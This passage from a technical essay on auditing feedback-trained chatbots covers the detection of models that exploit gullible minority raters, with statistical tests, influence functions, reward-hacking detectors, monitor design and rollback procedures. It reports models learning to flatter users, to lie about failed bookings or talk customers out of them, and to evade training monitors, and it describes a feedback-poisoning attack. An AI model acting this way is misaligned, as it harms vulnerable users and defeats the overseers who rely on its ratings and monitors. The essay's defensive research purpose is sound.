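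In simulations, this test could identify attackers who always favoured one model and otherwise voted at random. It failed against attackers who copied the public ranking in their other votes. The researchers tried adding random errors to the published ranking, so that anyone who copied it would also copy the errors. Larger errors made attackers easier to detect but made the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

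Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, measured several defences in simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Suspend users who repeat the same vote many times in a row | Removed about 80% of the ranking gain from one repetitive strategy |
| Apply the likelihood test | Worked against some strategies, but accuracy fell to 20% when attackers using one of them sometimes voted normally |
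| Discard votes that contradict a lopsided past result | The best strategies still gained six or seven places at the strictest setting, compared with nine or ten at the loosest |

Attackers who hid by mixing in normal votes lost less than 15% of their ranking gain. Gameable raters aren't trying to hide, but they would be hard to detect for a similar reason. Someone who rewards flattery about their marriage may rate recipes and spreadsheet formulas exactly as everyone else does, so a test of all their ratings together would mostly measure normal behaviour.

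Filtering out surprising votes creates another problem in a product with varied users. If most people dislike replies in Tagalog because they can't read them, the filter would remove the ratings of the people who can.

According to *LLM Hypnosis*, a single ordinary user can change a model's behaviour for everyone through the product's feedback features. The changes included false facts, less secure code and invented financial news. They persisted under both KTO and DPO (direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of replies), and the model's general abilities did not get worse. Every rating in the attack followed the product's rules, so a developer couldn't detect it just by looking for invalid feedback.

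This is also relevant to exploitation because it suggests that feedback from very few people can teach a model something specific. But an attacker aims all their feedback at one goal, whereas gameable raters don't coordinate. Nobody has shown that one person's sincere taste for flattery has a comparable effect.

### Why sincere raters need a different test

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) distinguishes three sources of unreliable votes. Apathetic voters click at random, adversarial voters try to promote a model, and arbitrary votes come from people who do their best on questions with no clear answer. In simulations, replacing 10% of Chatbot Arena votes with random ones moved two of three models by five places. When the 10% instead favoured a chosen model, that model rose four to nine places.

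Gameable raters don't fit any of these categories, because their ratings are sincere and may be perfectly consistent. Their ratings may look ordinary until the model learns to exploit their preferences.

When a model exploits a minority of raters, their ratings rise over training while the independently measured quality of the replies they receive stays flat or falls. To find exploitation, an auditor should compare each rater's ratings with that rater's earlier ones and with the change in reply quality. This differs from a test for bad faith, which compares a rater with other raters.

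This also simplifies the timing of checks. Chatbot Arena chose random times for its checks because cheaters might adapt to a schedule. Sincere raters have no reason to behave differently on the day of an audit, so the auditor can choose whatever schedule gives the most useful data.

### A test of each rater's change

The excess gap used earlier for segments has a version for individual raters. No one seems to have published a trial of it, but the steps follow from ordinary statistics:

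1. Use ratings of the old checkpoint to estimate how often people in general approve of replies that reviewers mark acceptable, and how often they approve of replies that reviewers mark unacceptable. In the example below, these rates are 80% and 30%.
2. For each rater, calculate how much the share of acceptable replies changed between the checkpoints. Multiply this by the difference between the two approval rates, here 50 points, to predict the change in the rater's approval.
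3. Subtract the predicted change from the actual change.
4. Divide the result by its standard error, to see whether it is larger than chance would explain.

In a hypothetical example, two raters each rate 20 replies from each checkpoint. Both approve of 60% of the old replies and 95% of the new ones.

| Share of acceptable replies (invented) | Predicted change in approval | Actual change | Unexplained change | In standard errors |
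|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell from 60% to 40% | −10 points | +35 points | 45 points | 3.3 |
| Rose from 60% to 100% | +20 points | +35 points | 15 points | 1.2 |

The two raters gave identical ratings, but only one was getting better replies. If nothing had changed except quality, chance would produce an unexplained rise of 3.3 standard errors or more in roughly five of every 10,000 raters. A product with many raters would therefore need a stricter threshold, as with any test repeated many times.

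The auditor should predict each rater's approval from how people in general react to bad replies, rather than from that rater's own past reactions. A gameable rater may have approved of flattering replies all along, and training may have supplied more of them. A prediction based on that rater's own record would then account for the whole rise in approval and hide the exploit. The auditor should also compare checkpoints to remove the effect of any generosity that stays constant.

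Scoring 40 replies for each of 10,000 raters takes 400,000 judgments. An auditor could instead find the raters whose approval rose most and score only the replies they received. A shortlist of 150 raters would need 6,000 judgments. The auditor should then measure these raters' approval again on separate ratings, as with any group chosen for its large gains.

### How many ratings each person must give

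Testing individuals works only if they rate often enough. Suppose a product has 10,000 users, 200 of them gameable, and the new model has raised approval among those 200 to 95%. Everyone else approves of 60% of replies. If each user has rated 20 of the new model's replies, the auditor could flag anyone who approved of at least 19. The probability that a gameable user passes this mark is

0.95²⁰ + 20 × 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.74

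which gives about 147 of the 200. The same calculation with 60% approval gives 0.0005, or about five of the other 9,800. With fewer ratings, the test gets much worse:

| Ratings per user | Flag users who approve of | Gameable users flagged | Other users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 or more | about 147 | about 5 |
| 10 | all 10 | about 120 | about 59 |
| 3 | all 3 | about 171 | about 2,117 |

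With three ratings per person, only about one in 13 flagged people is gameable, and the auditor can't set a stricter threshold because it already requires approval of all three replies. Even three ratings per person may be optimistic, since Chatbot Arena, a site built for voting, had collected only about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024, or fewer than three each.

The example also assumes that ordinary users all approve of the same share of replies, but some people give nearly everything a thumbs-up. If 5% of the 9,800 ordinary users approve of 95% of replies, the 20-rating test would flag about 361 of them, more than twice the number of gameable users it catches.

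Testing for a change in each person's approval mostly avoids this problem. Suppose each person also gave 20 ratings to the old checkpoint, and gameable users, like most others, approved of 60% of its replies. The auditor flags only people who approved of at most 15 old replies and at least 19 new ones. This catches about 140 gameable users, along with about five ordinary users and one of the naturally generous ones. If ordinary users' approval had also risen from 60% to 65% with the new model, the test would flag about 19 of them, so the auditor should still allow for a general improvement.

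Tests on individual raters still won't work for people who rate rarely. An auditor can partly address this by finding a trait that the flagged frequent raters share and using it to define a segment that includes occasional raters. This wouldn't work if the policy used a cue that only frequent raters provide, such as a long history of conversations.

### Models of annotator reliability

A much older way to assess raters compares several people's judgments of the same thing. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for combining doctors' conflicting assessments of patients. It assumes that every case has a true answer, which nobody observes, and that each rater has their own pattern of errors. If replies are either good or bad, that pattern consists of the rater's chance of approving a good reply and their chance of approving a bad one.

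The method starts with a guess at the true answers, usually the majority vote. It uses those answers to estimate each rater's two numbers, then improves the answers by giving more weight to accurate raters. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. A careless rater who approves 70% of everything will end up with 70% for both numbers, which shows that their ratings contain no information about quality.

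An auditor could estimate the two numbers separately for each checkpoint. If a rater used to approve of 30% of bad replies and now approves of 90%, the bad replies may have changed to suit the rater's tastes, as would happen if the model had learned to exploit that rater. The increase does not necessarily mean that the rater has become careless.

This method suits paid annotation far better than user feedback, because it generally needs at least three people to judge each reply. A developer could ask reviewers to rate a sample of users' conversations, but that would be close to the quality comparison described earlier.

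The method also relies on raters making their mistakes independently. Suppose ten raters judge an answer that contains a dead web link. Nine approve it without clicking the link, while the tenth clicks and rejects it. After many such cases, the method may rate the tenth rater as the unreliable one. If a model learns a trick that fools most raters, their agreement with each other can make them look accurate.

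Low agreement between raters is also hard to interpret. Zhao, Rush and Goyal asked four committed students to compare essays on open-ended questions, with clear instructions and unlimited time. Their agreement ranged from about −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Removing raters who disagree with others could therefore remove thoughtful people. Zhao and colleagues suggest that comparing whole rankings of models may work better, because people who disagree about single answers often agree about which model is better overall.

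Another option is to ask people to rate the same replies twice. In the SciArena study, experts agreed with each other on 82% of examples, but with their own judgments from at least two weeks earlier on 94%, so much of their disagreement reflected stable differences of opinion. Repeat ratings can help separate careless raters from sincere ones, but a gameable rater may approve the same flattering reply both times.

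### Tracing a change back to its raters

The methods so far examine people's ratings. Influence functions estimate how much each rating affected the reward model. For example, an auditor who finds that the model now scores a flattering reply far above an honest one could use them to estimate whose ratings caused this.

The direct way to find out is to remove one rating, retrain the reward model and see how the score changes. Repeating this for a million ratings would be hopelessly expensive, so influence functions approximate the answer from a single trained model. For a reward model trained on n ratings, the effect of including one rating on a chosen score is roughly

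effect ≈ −(1/n) × (gradient of the score)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on that rating)

A gradient lists how much a quantity would change as each of the model's adjustable numbers increases slightly on its own. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the rating, and H describes how the total loss curves around the trained model. A rating's effect on a score is large and positive when learning to predict that rating also raised the score.

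The auditor can apply this method to the difference in score between the flattering reply and the honest one, then add up the effects by rater or segment. If 2% of raters account for most of the difference, the reward model probably learned from them to prefer flattery. This is more direct evidence than a high concentration ratio, which shows who rated the new model higher but not whose ratings shaped it.

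*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that influence functions can detect complex biases among the people who label preference data. It also reports using them to help non-expert labellers move closer to experts' judgments. However, finding biased labels is a different task from finding sincere users whom a policy has learned to exploit.

Adding up effects by segment is important because individual effects can be misleadingly small. If 50 people all reward the same kind of flattery, removing any one of them barely changes the model, since it can learn the same preference from the other 49. The approximation also becomes less accurate when predicting the effect of removing a large group. For one suspicious segment, retraining the reward model without that segment's ratings is feasible and gives a more reliable answer.

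Two further gaps separate this calculation from the audit. It measures influence on the reward model, not on the policy, which goes through its own training and then generates the conversations that users rate next. Concentrated influence, like a concentrated gain, can also come from good personalisation.

### Dating the start of an exploit

If the auditor finds an exploit, it helps to know when it began. The auditor can then identify the last unaffected checkpoint, which is the right baseline, and narrow down which ratings could have caused the change.

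Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well detectors can date the start of reward hacking. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, using scores from a language-model judge, and deliberately gave the judge a bias. The reward was

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus was 1 if the reply had an irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a specific format. Because the researchers tracked the ordinary score separately, they could see when the model began to earn reward without improving.

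They dated the start of hacking to the first training step at which two measures were both high: the average gap between the reward and the ordinary score, and the share of high-scoring replies that contained the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, used the most common date as the reference, and reported the range of dates as its uncertainty.

The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight set-ups, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good replies than in bad ones, perhaps because ordinary training reinforced the feature along with the good replies. Flattery might follow the same pattern, since warmth often accompanies a helpful answer, but the study did not test this. Once hacking began, use of the feature increased by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in five of the six cases.

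The detectors had access to the prompts, replies and total rewards, but not the ordinary scores or the bonuses. The best was a language-model agent that compared replies from early and late in training, proposed a possible shortcut, and searched for the step where it appeared. It found the hacking in all six runs and dated its start with an average error of 20 steps. General-purpose coding agents also found all six but dated them less accurately, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Comparing steps makes a steady rise in self-praise easy to see, even though a single reply full of it may look merely odd.

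An auditor can apply the two measures by treating user ratings as the reward and the independent quality score as the ordinary score. The auditor should calculate the gap within each segment, because an average over the whole product could hide a gap confined to a few users. When the auditor doesn't know what the shortcut is, the second measure could be the share of the highest-rated replies that went to one segment.

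Ratings from a small segment are noisy, so a single bad week proves little. A cumulative sum, a method factories have used since the 1950s to detect machines drifting out of adjustment, combines evidence over time. Each week, the auditor adds the segment's excess gap to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance for noise. If the total falls below zero, the auditor resets it to zero. The table uses an allowance of 5 points and an alarm level of 15.

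| Week | Excess gap (invented) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 17 |

The alarm goes off in week 6, and the point where the total last left zero suggests that the change began in week 4. A lower alarm level would detect an exploit sooner but produce more false alarms.

The experiments by Wang and colleagues were easier than detecting exploitation of a minority of raters. Each run had one planted bias, which rewarded the same feature in every conversation, and the judge applied it far more consistently than people would. An exploit aimed at a few users would be rare in the training logs, so an auditor would do better to give the detector conversations from one suspicious segment at a time.

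## Acting on a finding while training continues

Once an auditor has confirmed an exploit and found when it began, the developer can return to the last unaffected checkpoint. But if training resumes with the same reward, the policy will probably learn the exploit again, so the developer also has to change how ratings affect training.

### Changing whose ratings count

In the running example, 2% of users give 6% of the ratings. Their approval rises from 50% to 95%, while everyone else's rises from 60% to 61%. The table shows how much the training objective rewards the policy for exploiting the small group under five ways of combining ratings.

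| How training combines ratings | Gain from exploiting the group (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Every rating counts equally | 2.70 points |
| Every user counts equally | 0.90 points |
| The group's ratings don't count | 0 |
| Median of 50 equal segments | 0 |
| Only the least satisfied segment counts | 11 points |

Every figure would be the same if the 2% were Tagalog speakers whose approval rose because the model had learned their language. These rules use only ratings, so none of them can remove the reward for exploiting a group without also removing the reward for serving it better.

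Capping each user's total weight is the mildest change. If every user counts equally, the group's share of the gain falls from about 74% to about 48%. The cap corrects for how often the group's members rate, but the policy still gains 0.90 points by flattering them and loses nothing elsewhere.

A cap is more useful when the policy has only a rough cue to which users are gameable. Suppose a third of the users who mention a divorce are gameable, and they rate three times as often as the others. They supply 60% of the ratings in those conversations, which is above the 44% at which flattery began to raise reward in the first illustration. With a cap they supply 33%, so flattery no longer raises reward. But if everyone who mentions a divorce is gameable, flattery gets the higher rating in those conversations no matter how the developer weights their ratings.

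Nie and colleagues used a related cap at Meta, where no single chat character could account for more than 3% of the conversations selected for training. The cap applied to characters rather than users, so a few devoted users could still have supplied most of one character's conversations.

Dropping the segment's ratings removes the reward for flattering its members, but it also discards their useful feedback, such as low ratings for wrong recipes or poor Tagalog. The illustrative classifier from earlier flags 6.5% of users, so the developer would drop the ratings of three ordinary users for every gameable one. It also misses a fifth of gameable users, whose ratings would stay in training. If they share a cue with the gameable users it caught, the policy could learn from the remaining ratings to flatter both groups. Down-weighting the segment's ratings instead keeps some of the useful feedback,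 but any weight above zero also leaves some reward for flattery.

A median or trimmed mean across segments limits the influence of small groups without requiring the developer to identify them. Suppose a product has 50 equal-sized segments, one of which contains exactly the gameable users. Approval rises by 45 points in that segment and by 1 point in the other 49. The mean gain is 1.88 points, but the median is 1, as is the trimmed mean after the developer discards the highest and lowest segments. However, the median would also stay at 1 if approval in that segment fell to zero, so training on the median would not reward the policy for serving those users. The protection also depends on how users are divided into segments. If gameable users make up 2% of each segment, exploiting them raises every segment's average, and therefore the median, by 0.9 points.

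Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied a median for a different reason. They wanted a strategyproof method, in which no rater can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. They prove that in the worst case, any fully strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of raters. The proof draws on a classic voting result that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can serve most people badly.

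Their own method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median, and allows cautiously for errors in the estimates. It avoids the worst case by making extra assumptions and settling for approximate strategyproofness. But it needs many comparisons from every rater, which a product that collects occasional thumbs-up clicks doesn't have. Gameable raters are also sincere, so guaranteeing that nobody benefits from lying doesn't protect them. Only the median's effects on small groups are relevant here, since it limits their influence but also neglects their preferences.

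### Why favouring the worst-off group can misfire

A developer worried about neglecting minorities might do the opposite and favour whichever group is least satisfied. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes learning a separate reward model for each group and then choosing the policy that maximises

(lowest mean reward of any group) − β × (drift from the starting model)

where β sets the strength of the usual penalty for drift. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges a society by its worst-off members.

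In the running example, the gameable group starts with the lowest approval, 50%, because its members dislike honest answers. The objective would therefore give their approval the most weight. Flattering them until their approval matches everyone else's 61% would raise the lowest approval by 11 points, compared with a gain of 0.90 when every user counts equally. The incentive would end once the group reached 61%, so the policy might flatter its members only some of the time, but it would learn to flatter them much faster.

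The same objective works as intended for the Tagalog speakers, but it fails for the gameable group because it treats low approval as a sign of poor service. A developer could instead apply it to an independent quality score. Flattery would then lower the group's score, and the objective would discourage it.

A small group can also provide too little data for max-min training to learn what its members want. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated one of the original max-min experiments, in which a majority preferred positive film reviews and a minority preferred short ones. For this reason, the minority had to make up about 20% of the population before its results came close to the majority's.

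The researchers propose learning features that all groups share from everyone's ratings, and using each group's own ratings only to decide how much each feature matters to it. Their bound on the error then shrinks with the square root of the total number of ratings, rather than the number from that group. For a group that supplies 2% of ratings, this makes the bound about seven times smaller. That should help a neglected minority, but it could also help a reward model learn a gullible minority's preference for flattery.

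### Safety data and filtered examples

Instead of reweighting people, a developer can try to stop the policy from learning the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues tried two ways of doing this in their simulations.

The researchers first mixed public safety data into every round of training. The data consisted of pairs of replies that people had compared for helpfulness or harmlessness, which the researchers split into good and bad examples. This did not help much, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. A second safety dataset did little better. The added data did improve the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so a developer relying on them would have thought the problem was shrinking.

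One likely reason is that ordinary safety data contains few conversations like the ones in which the model learned to cause harm. In the 2% example, if safety data made up three-quarters of the training data, the group's share of all examples would fall from 2% to 0.5%. But if the safety data never includes the cue, every example that includes it still rewards flattery, so the policy can learn to behave well in the safety examples and flatter people who give the cue.

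Their second method was the GPT-4o-mini filter described earlier. They tried four versions of it:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
- the same task with a written set of principles
- a harm rating from 1 to 5, with anything above 2 rejected
- the general instruction again, but with rejected conversations used as bad examples instead of discarded.

The filters often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. Using the 5-point rating and the bad examples together did not seem to combine their advantages.

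In booking-assistance, filtering led the assistant to stop lying about failed bookings and start talking customers out of booking instead. The new behaviour is probably harder to detect from later complaints, because a customer eventually discovers a false booking, but someone talked out of a trip may never find out why.

In therapy-talk, where the filter worked better, the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that got through. Those that pleased gameable users most still got the highest ratings, and training apparently pushed the model further in that direction. Filtering therefore limits what the policy can copy but doesn't remove the incentive to please these users.

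### Keeping part of the audit out of training

When a developer uses a score to choose training examples, the policy learns to produce replies that score well. *hacktrace* (2026) notes that this creates a feedback loop, because training changes the behaviour that the monitor has to detect. If the audit then uses the same score, a good result could mean that the exploit has gone or that the judge no longer detects it. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) found both outcomes in runs that differed only in their random seed. These runs reached the same low monitor score, but some contained little reward hacking while others consisted almost entirely of it.

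Switching to another judge may not fully solve this. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a loophole in the tests, and penalised it when a language-model judge detected an exploit. In three of these runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%, although Qwen3-4B had never trained against them. The researchers caution that stronger judges or better instructions might have reduced the loss of accuracy.

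They also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Even one that was right only 70% of the time suppressed exploits at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Random mistakes leave no pattern for a policy to learn, whereas a real monitor repeats the same kinds of mistakes. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will perform once a policy trains against it.

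A developer should therefore divide the audit before training begins. One part can guide training, and the other stays in reserve:

- **Segments:** the developer monitors some groupings without using them to reweight, filter or penalise anything.
- **Scores:** at least one judge takes no part in training. Because judges can share weaknesses, the reserve should also include evidence from outside language models, such as expert reviews and booking records.
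- **Prompt pairs:** the training team doesn't see some of the cues or the conversations used to test them.
- **Users:** a random sample from every segment rates replies as usual, but their ratings never enter training.

If a fifth of users are reserved, detecting a 10-point gap in a 2% segment takes about 94,000 ratings across the product at each checkpoint, instead of 18,800. Reserving some paired-prompt tests and quality scores is much less demanding because they don't depend on ratings.

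Choosing a checkpoint by its audit score also makes the audit a somewhat less independent check on that checkpoint. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints with the same true excess gap and releases the one with the lowest measured gap. On average, that measured gap will be 1.9 standard errors below the true gap. The final check before release should therefore use evidence that the developer did not use to choose the checkpoint.

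### The case for training on audit results

Some developers might object that withholding audit findings from training wastes the audit. If reviewers know that a model is flattering people who want to relapse, it seems perverse not to use that knowledge to correct it. Small segments also provide little evidence, so reserving some of it weakens both the repair and the audit.

The best support for this objection comes from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a clinical counselling model using a reward model that had learned from psychologists' preferences. Every five training steps, a large language model read 32 replies, looked for habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and could add one penalty. A smaller judge then checked every new reply, and the training reward became

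reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties the reply triggered.

The system removed a penalty once no sampled reply triggered it. Many penalties covered verbal habits that are harmful mainly when repeated. For example, without penalties, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

The team measured quality with MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health support conversations. Near the end of training, the model with penalties scored 3.84, against 3.39 for the model without them, although the reward model scored it lower. The language model that proposed the penalties also judged this benchmark, which could have biased the result. But another judge, Kimi K3, also scored the model with penalties higher, at 4.05 against 3.59.

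The team also tried to repair the reward model by supplementing its roughly 30,000 original examples with about 15,000 pairs of replies that demonstrated the problems they had found. Quality still rose and then fell during training, and the policy developed problems that were mostly different from the ones the new pairs targeted.

Wong and colleagues provide further evidence from a medical chatbot that learned to agree with patients' mistaken diagnoses. Their first attempts at monitoring had little effect or only partly worked. They then used a more sensitive threshold, easier training questions and a more capable judge. Together these changes reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, with no loss of accuracy.

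So developers should use audit findings in training. But neither study shows that a reserved audit is unnecessary, since both relied on measures that training did not use. Neither looked for exploitation of a minority either. The sampling used by Baldo and colleagues is poorly suited to detecting it, because each sample of replies covers only 16 prompts, and the system accepts a new penalty only if the habit appears in replies to at least two of them. If 2% of prompts came from gameable users, only about 4% of samples would include two or more such prompts. To use this method on a flagged segment, a developer would have to sample that segment deliberately.

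### When to audit and when to roll back

How often to audit depends on how quickly evidence arrives. Nie and colleagues tested each newly deployed model on randomly chosen users for seven days, long enough to collect many ratings but too short for most one-week follow-ups. A developer could keep a small share of users on the old version for longer. The following schedule is a proposal based on the tests described earlier, not an established practice.

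| When | What to run |
|---|---|
| Before users see a candidate | Paired-prompt tests on known cues, and quality scores for replies to old messages from each segment |
| During the A/B test | The decomposition by segment, with planned early checks for severe exploits |
| Every week | The running total of each suspicious segment's excess gap, and a comparison with the checkpoint from before feedback training |
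| Every few months, and before any major change to the reward | The reserved tests, expert review and a search for new cues |

A developer who retrains a model every few hours can't wait for the whole schedule. They could run the automated tests on every candidate and pool ratings for the other tests, while limiting how far the model can drift between full audits.

The developer should write down the conditions for stopping before seeing any results, so that a model's popularity doesn't influence them. If the only finding is a concentrated gain, the developer should investigate it and delay any wider release. If the segment also has a significant excess gap, the developer should pause training on its ratings and hold back the checkpoint. If reviewers confirm even a few examples of a cue leading the model to give seriously harmful advice, such as telling someone to stop taking their medication,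 the developer should roll back at once, whatever the ratings show.

Pausing training should require less evidence than making a permanent change, because an unnecessary pause delays training by a few days, while a missed exploit harms people every day. Catching the problem early also means fewer people are exposed to it. In a hypothetical product with 10 million users, 2% of them gameable, a full release would expose 200,000 gameable users, while a test on 1% of users would expose 2,000.

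OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day, but restoring an old policy is only part of the repair. If the reward model learned from the exploited ratings, the developer has to retrain it too. A successful repair should lower approval. In the running example, removing the exploit would cut the pooled reward gain from 3.64 points to 0.94, which would look like a serious regression to anyone watching only the average. The developer should predict this drop and check that quality in the segment improves as approval falls.

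For every audit, the developer should record the segments, when it finalized them, and each segment's share of the training examples. It should also record the number of tests it ran, the judge's version and instructions, and which data had influenced training. The record should include the decision, who made it, and any objections from people who had tested the model. Otherwise a later reviewer can't tell whether the developer moved a threshold after seeing the result.

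### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers can test a released chatbot with invented users, but they can't see the conversations it trained on, so they don't know which cues to try. An independent auditor therefore needs some access to the developer's systems, though not necessarily to readable conversations.

The auditor could write the segment definitions and analysis code, and the developer could run the code inside its own system and release only totals for sufficiently large groups. The auditor could also keep the reserved prompt pairs and run them on both checkpoints, so that the training team never has access to them. The auditor could be academic researchers under a confidentiality agreement, a specialist firm, or a regulator with the necessary legal powers.

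The auditor would still have to trust that the data was complete. To make later changes detectable, the developer could give the auditor a cryptographic hash of the rating log before learning which segments the auditor would choose. The auditor could also supply records of invented raters with a known pattern of exploitation, which the developer would add to a copy of the data. If the analysis missed this pattern, the auditor would have reason to doubt a finding of no exploitation among the real users.

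These checks would not show whether the developer had logged every rating, or whether a segment's higher approval came from better replies. To judge the replies, someone independent has to read some conversations. The developer could ask a random sample of users in each segment for permission, but gullible or distressed people may be unusually likely to agree or to refuse. A reviewer could instead work inside the developer's system and read conversations with names and other identifying details removed, although a detailed account of someone's marriage or illness can still identify that person.
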